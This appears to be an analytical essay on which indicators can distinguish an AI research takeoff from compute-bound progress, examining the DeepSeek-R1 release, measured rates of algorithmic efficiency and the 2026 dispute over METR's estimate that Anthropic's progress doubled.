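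Another change is to measure how reliably a model succeeds rather than its best performance. A research project has many steps, and one undetected mistake can ruin it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step project without error 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of nine percentage points. AI can't take over research without something like 99% reliability per step, but compute-bound progress could produce impressive demonstrations without it. Reliability that high might be twice as likely under takeoff as under compute-bound progress. The ratio would be lower if the improvement were limited to tasks that software can check.

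Comparing companies can also help show whether a slowdown extends across the industry. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 but grew by only about 25% between the end of July and the end of October, which on its own looks like the start of a slowdown. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's run rate rose from just over $40 billion to about $70 billion. The industry was still growing quickly, and customers may have been choosing a different supplier.

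The gap between companies' best models may be more informative than either company's score. Parekh reports both at 174. If AI were speeding up its own improvement inside one company, that company should pull away from rivals with similar numbers of chips. Under compute-bound progress, the gap should roughly follow the difference in compute, and in a plateau the followers should catch up. Suppose a gap of at least 7 points, about half a year's progress, has a probability of 0.35 in a takeoff, 0.10 under compute-bound progress and 0.03 in a plateau. Such a gap would favor takeoff over compute-bound progress by 3.5 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than any measure in the first table provides. But a tie would count against takeoff by only about 1.4 to 1, because two companies could take off together or the leader could keep its best model to itself.

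### Why people choose weak measures

These measures are popular partly because they are convenient. Companies report revenue and spending every quarter, and anyone can look up a benchmark score. Psychologists found another reason in a 1979 experiment, in which Michael Doherty and three colleagues gave people two facts and two rival hypotheses. Participants could look up two of the four probabilities that linked the facts to the hypotheses. The useful choice was to look up the probability of the same fact under both hypotheses, since that gives a likelihood ratio. Most people chose pairs that gave no ratio, typically learning about one hypothesis and neglecting its rival, and then drew a conclusion anyway. Doherty's group called this pseudodiagnosticity.

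In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981) repeated the result with 167 students. The students imagined finding a pot from either Coral Island or Shell Island that had a wide mouth and a curved handle. A student who asked only about Coral Island would learn that 61% of its pots had wide mouths and 52% had curved handles, and would probably conclude that the pot came from there. But the figures for Shell Island were 66% and 58%, so both features were weak evidence for Shell Island.

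Only 20% of the control group chose a useful pair on the first problem, and 33% did on the fourth. Lucky correct guesses reinforced the mistake. Forty-one students in this group chose a useless pair on the third problem but still named the right island, and all 41 chose a useless pair again on the fourth. Something similar may have happened in AI forecasting. People who inferred rapid progress from benchmark records have mostly been right since 2024, so they have little reason to ask whether the records also fitted other scenarios.

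To remedy this, Doherty and colleagues made a second group look up a third figure each time, so that everyone saw the figures for one fact under both hypotheses. By the fourth problem, 71% of that group chose a useful pair unprompted. Filling in an indicator's likelihood under every scenario forces the same comparison.

The students may have been less foolish than they seem. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi argue in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* (2009) that in the standard version of the task, where people know one figure and can ask for one more, the usual choice is often the best one. Suppose a student knows that 61% of Coral pots have wide mouths, and treats each unknown percentage as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The student then expects about 50% of Shell pots to have wide mouths, so the known figure already favours Coral. With no more information, choosing Coral is right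 55% of the time. Asking how common wide mouths are on Shell Island raises the chance of a correct choice to 62%, while asking how common curved handles are on Coral Island, the usual choice, raises it to 64%.

This defence works only for someone who knows nothing about the rival hypothesis. It doesn't excuse citing a benchmark record as evidence of takeoff, because it is easy to work out that compute-bound progress would bring records too. The habit also seems to persist in experiments designed to avoid the dispute. *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions* (Anderson and Doherty, 2023) reports three such studies, in which people again tended to seek nondiagnostic information, although some fairly consistently preferred the diagnostic kind. Professional training doesn't reliably prevent the habit, since Kern and Doherty found the same tendency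 among advanced medical students.

*Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) cites earlier research suggesting that people look for more diagnostic information when choosing between two actions than when inferring which hypothesis is true. A government might therefore get better indicators by asking its analysts what would make them choose one policy over another than by asking them which future is coming.

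### When looking for expected results makes sense

It would be wrong to conclude that people should stop looking for what their favoured scenario predicts. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test and show that it is often the best way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose an astronomer has a rule for which stars have planets. The astronomer can look at stars that should have planets, which is a positive test, or at stars that should not. If planets are rare and the rule picks out about the right number of stars, then

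chance that a positive test refutes the rule ≈ [(1 − p) / p] × chance that a negative test does

where p is the share of stars that have planets. If p is 10%, a positive test is nine times as likely to expose an error.

Positive tests fail when the truth is broader than the hypothesis. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people had to discover a rule that fitted the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "increasing by two" and tried examples such as 6, 8, 10, which all fitted because the real rule was "any increasing numbers". Testing for a takeoff by checking whether AI keeps improving has the same problem, because the check will also succeed if progress is compute-bound.

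Positive tests also fail when rival hypotheses predict similar answers. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert, and often chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question. Asking about a typical extrovert trait would have been fine if introverts usually lacked it. A believer in takeoff can likewise keep looking for signs of takeoff, provided those signs would be surprising under compute-bound progress, such as an accelerating gain in capability per unit of compute.

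### What weak measures are still good for

A measure may still be worth collecting even if it would look the same in every scenario. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power station needs to know how many data centres will open nearby, so the $720–740 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 is relevant whichever scenario is true. A security agency needs to know what the best current model can do, even if the model's score was expected. Adoption figures show which industries would suffer most from a sudden outage or a bad update.

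These measures also test assumptions that the scenarios share. All three assume that investment continues, and takeoff and compute-bound progress also assume that models keep improving. Each quarter of high spending confirms the first assumption without favouring any scenario. If spending fell by half, forecasters would have to move probability to the residual scenario, and many of the likelihoods they had assigned to other indicators would no longer apply.

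## The DeepSeek-R1 release as a test of algorithmic against compute-driven progress

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Many investors and commentators treated the release as evidence that better algorithms could replace computing power. If algorithms had made compute secondary, compute-bound gradual progress would have become much less likely, and a software-driven takeoff would have had one fewer obstacle.

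### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model it had made by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3.

The famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the official training run and, as DeepSeek stated, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, because it is based only on chip-hours.

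R1 added little to this. Guo, Yang and colleagues, in the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), put its training at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. That total omits their preparatory experiments on a smaller model. They also compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten | 96.3% | 96.6% |
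| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider, code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and programming but trailed it in science, code editing and factual knowledge. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek was about four months behind.

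On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, this wiped out $593 billion of market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. The cost figure had been public for a month by then. The new development was that DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. The timing of the fall therefore reflects when investors noticed DeepSeek more than when the evidence became available.

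### Four readings

In the most dramatic reading, algorithms had made compute secondary. Two days after the selloff, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued a milder version, that Chinese engineers were learning to use scarce compute more efficiently and export controls might therefore be speeding up China's progress. Stronger versions relied on cost comparisons. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models. In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science still described DeepSeek's system as trained "at a fraction of the cost of Western competitors".

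The way DeepSeek trained R1 gives this reading some support. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, describes a preliminary version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the base model problems with known answers and rewarded it for solving them correctly, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. This training used about $200,000 worth of chip time and raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the method needs a reliable way to check answers, and Guo and colleagues say extending it to tasks without one, such as writing, remains an open problem.

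Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained the same gain differently in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so every company was still spending little on it and could get huge improvements by spending $1 million instead of $100,000. For a short time, several companies could build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more.

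Amodei mainly argued that V3 was on trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading US models of a year earlier, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the actual saving was no more than eightfold. His summary was that DeepSeek had come close to US models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

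A third reading was that DeepSeek had undisclosed help, and some people suspected that its models had learned from OpenAI's. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues concede that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, but they deny adding such data on purpose. R1-Zero can't have improved by copying answers during reinforcement learning, but reasoning that its base model had picked up from OpenAI's models could have made that learning easier.

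Others suspected that DeepSeek had undisclosed chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with the investment firm High-Flyer, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 290 times the headline figure of $5.576 million, but it covers the whole fleet, whereas the headline figure covers renting 2,048 chips for about two months.

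The reported run does not require hidden chips. By the usual approximation, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Dividing by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training phase gives 340 trillion calculations per chip per second, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is quite achievable. Outsiders can verify the model's size but, as Amodei notes, not the number of tokens.

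The last reading was that compute still decided who led. Amodei held this view too. On this view, better methods don't reduce companies' spending, because they put the savings into training smarter models, and most of their chips go to research and to runs that never become products. A company with fewer chips could come within months of the leaders without overtaking them. Amodei also thought DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of a major US company's total, which hardly made it a small outsider. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, and outsiders can't check what he says about Sonnet's cost. But the argument that a final run is a small part of a company's computing doesn't depend on trusting him, because DeepSeek's own report also distinguishes the final run from the company's other computing.

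### How probable the release was

These readings overlap, so it would be wrong to divide 100% among them, but each one still implies how likely the release was. The probabilities below are rough judgements, and hindsight has probably affected them.

| Reading | A cheap model some months behind the frontier | If so, a cost over 25 times below that of comparable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms had made compute secondary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
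| Efficiency was improving at its usual rate | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek used others' outputs or undisclosed chips | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Compute still decided who led | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The release itself barely discriminates between the scenarios. Its largest likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. That is 0.8 decibans, less than the smallest weight of evidence that Good thought people could perceive. Followers usually catch up cheaply because they can start from published methods and skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. It was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected savings. Amodei considered that important for geopolitics, but it has little bearing on whether algorithms or compute drive progress.

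The size of the saving would have been much better evidence. If V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, that would have favoured the view that algorithms had made compute secondary over the on-trend view by about 17 to 1. But if the "a few" tens of millions spent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet means $30–50 million, V3 cost only a fifth to a ninth as much, and a saving below 25-fold favours the on-trend view by 1.9 to 1. The headline cost therefore misled anyone who didn't check what US models cost and how fast that cost was already falling.

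### Measured rates of algorithmic progress

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess, and it included cheaper hardware. The best-known measurement at the time was Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the year. The effect of the year, with size and data held fixed, represents better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

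Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold saving each year. With Amodei's factor of two for V3's lower quality, V3 should cost 5.7 times less than a US model from a year earlier, or about four to 11 times less across the confidence interval. The estimated saving of five to nine times falls inside that range. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the factor of two doesn't apply, and V3 was up to about three times cheaper than the central estimate predicts. That would be impressive engineering, but compute would still be far from secondary.

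This comparison works for V3 but not for R1, because Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. They left out later improvements such as reinforcement learning.

Their equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the innovations behind the total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues' rate implied. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The changes they tested cut the compute needed by only 7.9-fold when combined. Multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7-fold, which is higher because some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations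 they had not tested still gave less than 100-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes and found most of the missing gain in scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat the older LSTM network by more as the training runs grew. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

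| Source of efficiency | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | Little or not at all |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | Mostly |

The scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain when measured in logarithms. At a very small scale, the total gain might have been only 20-fold.

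The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The estimate assumes a trend continues far beyond the data, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change it a lot. The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on the exact number. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their equation in which the benefit of scale could vary, and these predicted new results about as well as the version they chose, so they could not tell from their data which kind of progress had occurred.

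### How scale blurs the two hypotheses

The formula for effective compute requires separate values for training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency depends on how much compute a company uses, part of the gain in effective compute comes from both factors together.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design, also used in V3, in which only part of the model processes each token. The algorithm doesn't change from one model to the next. Yet algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when the models are compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with larger training runs. There is no growth when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, since the advantage stays at twofold.

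The 63% figure is based on the assumption that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If it grew only twofold, apparent algorithmic progress would drop to about 28% a year, even if researchers were just as inventive. A surge in training compute would look like faster algorithmic progress.

This is a problem for indicator A, the capability gain not explained by compute growth. If an analyst subtracts compute's contribution at a fixed rate, the scale-dependent part stays in the remainder. Indicator A could then rise because companies were building larger data centres, and the analyst would mistake compute-bound progress for the start of a takeoff. One remedy is to compare new methods with recent ones at the same compute budget, where any gain must come from the methods, and to repeat the comparison at several budgets.

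The opposite mistake is also possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when a company has enough training compute to exploit them. AI could then automate research and find far better algorithms, but capability would not rise much until the company got more chips. Progress would look compute-bound to an outsider even though AI had taken over the research.

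V3 doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses either, because its training run, though cheap, was large enough to benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. It used about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 level in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. A better test would have been a model that matched the leading models using only the 2023 level of compute.

### What would have discriminated

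In January 2025, an analyst could have listed several observations that were likelier under one of the two readings, dramatic or compute, than under the other. The likelihoods are again rough judgements.

| Observation by late 2026 | If algorithms had made compute secondary | If compute decided who led | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders' spending on compute keeps rising | 0.40 | 0.95 | Yes |
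| A company with far fewer chips takes the overall lead | 0.50 | 0.05 | No |
| The gap between the best Chinese and US models narrows during 2026 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes, on benchmarks |

Spending provided the clearest evidence. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares were in effect betting that AI companies would need fewer chips. Instead, the largest technology firms' capital spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and kept rising in 2026. Capital spending is a weak measure for distinguishing takeoff from compute-bound progress, but here it favours the compute reading by 2.4 to 1 because the algorithmic reading gave a reason to expect a fall. The ratio is no higher because cheaper AI also attracts more users, so companies could have bought more chips to serve customers even if training had needed fewer.

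No company with far fewer chips has taken the lead. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, came sixth on LiveBench, a test of reasoning and problem-solving, and an Anthropic model came first. Under the dramatic reading, any talented team should have been able to take the lead, so this outcome favours the compute reading by 1.9 to 1.

The gap between US and Chinese models did narrow, which favours the algorithmic explanation. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the best Chinese model 15% behind the best US one early in 2026, about 9% behind in May and 3% behind by October. 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, came fourth on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best US model. China Daily's *China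 narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) describes a growing group of Chinese developers that match DeepSeek.

Amodei had expected reasoning models of R1's quality to diverge in performance again as companies spent more. The 15% gap a year after R1's near-tie with o1 fits that forecast, although the two comparisons used different tests. The rapid catch-up afterwards fits it less well.

The 3% gap is also larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4, so V4.1 Flash lost about 14% more points. The best models' scores bunch together as a test gets easier for them. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different periods on a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The October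 figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2.

Chinese models improved in practical usefulness as well as in test scores. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. R1's developers had admitted that it could not use tools such as search engines and was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering. Judged by their usefulness for such work, Chinese models were further behind in January 2025 than the comparison with o1 suggested, and much closer in 2026.

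If benchmarks have a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer about the gap, the likelihood ratio for the gap falls from 2.3 to 1.4 in favour of algorithms. If we treat the three observations as independent, together they then favour the compute reading by about 3.3 to 1. This evidence is modest, but much stronger than what the release provided. It also doesn't show that algorithms were unimportant, since under the on-trend reading they already reduce the compute needed severalfold every year.

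The gap could have closed because Chinese developers found better methods or because they got more compute. Bloomberg credits both their growing expertise and their skill at adapting models to Chinese-made chips. Figures for the research and training compute used for V4.1 Flash and its US rivals would be the most useful evidence for separating these explanations, but they are still missing. If DeepSeek came within 3% of the leader using a tenth of the leader's total compute, the case for algorithmic progress would be much stronger than R1 made it. If it used half, the narrow gap would be roughly what we would expect if compute drove progress.

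## What is speeding up AI research: the 2026 dispute

Missing compute figures are also central to a dispute about why Anthropic's models have improved unusually fast since late 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled and that AI was the main cause, and the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in response. If METR is right, Anthropic could be in the early part of a software-driven takeoff. Others think Anthropic sped up because it put more chips into research or caught up on a training method that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier.

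### METR's assessment

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

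The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies a trend of about 15 points a year before October 2025.

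That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

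Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly helping people do research, and could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training.

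Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The index results are public, so readers can examine the case that progress sped up, but the 80% figure rests largely on evidence they can't see. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share. For outsiders, the 80% is therefore an informed opinion and weaker evidence than the measurements behind it.

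### Faster progress has several possible causes

In the earlier example, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew about 16-fold. For a logarithmic capability index to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow about 250-fold a year. A company could achieve this by increasing training compute 84-fold a year while efficiency still tripled, or by increasing efficiency 48-fold a year while training compute still grew 5.3-fold. A doubled pace alone therefore barely helps distinguish a takeoff from a surge in hardware.

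If METR's finding on training compute is right, it rules out the first possibility. But a 48-fold gain in efficiency could come from AI doing more of the research, more chips for experiments, or one unusually good new method.

The shape of the acceleration gives some clues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the newest internal models makes that explanation hard to sustain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers a reason for such a jump, citing leaked information which suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than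 Opus. If Mythos Preview used more compute than the trend predicts, progress might slow again with later models.

After METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist added a note to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that gives a different explanation. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Each company had one such speedup, so Anthropic's may have come from the same large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, adopted later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not good enough at the time.

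This alternative is serious and testable. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should be going through a second acceleration, because its staff also have strong coding agents. Both companies' best models scored 174 on the public index in November, near the upper edge of what the trend since 2024 would predict. That score is compatible with a second acceleration at OpenAI but far from enough to establish one.

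### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts METR's conclusion and calculates, in three steps, how much AI must be helping researchers for that conclusion to be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step goes from overall progress to better methods. Training compute is responsible for part of the progress and has not sped up, so methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two to double the total. If s is the share of the earlier progress that came from training compute, then

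speed-up in methods = (overall speed-up − s) / (1 − s)

For a doubling, this gives 2.5 if s is a third and 3 if s is a half, which matches Cotra's range. With the growth rates in the example above, s is 60% and the result is 3.5. Cotra then widens the range to 2–3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The second step goes from methods to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

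pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. A two- to threefold speed-up would therefore require AI to have made researchers four to nine times as productive when the acceleration began.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so staying at double speed takes more and more labour. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so the gain from AI has to keep growing. Cotra suggests that it may now be around tenfold. As a rough check, the equation from the takeoff models implies that the gain has to grow about ninefold a year if r is 1, efficiency used to triple each year and its growth rate has doubled. A gain that started at fourfold would need to reach twelvefold after six months.

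A tenfold gain here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. That is a much larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar gain. In informal polls, they estimate that the best internal model speeds them up by a factor of about 12.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table assumes s is 0.5 and leaves out the last step. Its final column shows the labour gain required if research compute rose above its old trend by the same factor as labour.

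| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labour gain, research compute on trend | Labour gain, research compute rising equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 4.8 | 23 | 4.8 |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for overall progress becomes 1.4 to 23 for labour. The assumption about research compute matters almost as much and is the one Tadepalli disputes.

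### Research compute as the missing factor

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Ideas and code get cheap, while testing them still takes compute. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

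Suppose AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and Anthropic raises research compute to 2.8 times its old trend. The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so software progress becomes 2.8 times as fast. Measured in logarithms, labour contributes 55% of that speed-up and compute 45%. METR credits four-fifths of the acceleration to AI, and applying the 55% to that portion reduces AI's share to 44%, which is less than half.

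METR's finding on training compute does not contradict this, because the chips used for experiments are a separate quantity. In one interview, a researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more of them. This supports the claim, because more experiments normally take more chips.

However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and does not measure it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady fourfold growth would already have been part of the earlier pace, so compute can explain an acceleration only if research compute has grown faster than it used to. The spending totals also include the compute used to serve customers, whose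 demand has risen steeply.

Anthropic may also have increased research compute much less than proportionally, since chips are scarce and those moved to research can't earn revenue. If research compute rose to only 1.6 times its old trend, labour would account for 80% of the 2.8-fold speed-up, and researchers would have to be about 4.5 times as productive. Knowing whether research compute rose to 1.6 or 2.8 times its old trend could settle most of this argument, but Anthropic has not published the figure.

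Some of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's example, taking away AI but leaving the extra chips would cut the speed-up from 2.8 to 1.6, which removes two-thirds of the gain. But if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying, then without AI it wouldn't have had the chips either, and the whole gain counts as due to AI. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could therefore both be defensible. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for telling the scenarios apart, because in a software-driven takeoff, AI progress accelerates without a matching acceleration in hardware. The accounting also matters for policy, because a limit on research compute would slow progress considerably if compute contributes nearly half of the acceleration.

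### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy also separates these two questions. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

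This is a better signpost than most, because a surge in hardware alone would not trigger it. Its weakness is that the best estimate is almost exactly at the cutoff. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

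The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so whether the company reports 1.97 or 2.03 is close to chance. A threshold on the probability would work better. For example, Anthropic could act once it thinks a doubling is at least 30% likely. The second condition is also loose, because readers might disagree about whether Tadepalli's 44% counts as "plausibly attributable" to AI.

### Google DeepMind and the sceptics

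Google DeepMind reported the opposite of METR's result in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

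Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to disagree a few weeks later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements are compatible if AI has become necessary to keep progress at its usual rate. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory that stopped using AI might slow down, so AI can be a major factor in its gains even if those gains come no faster than before. Releases can also become more frequent while each one improves less. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it is based on a measured index, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a judgement in an interview.

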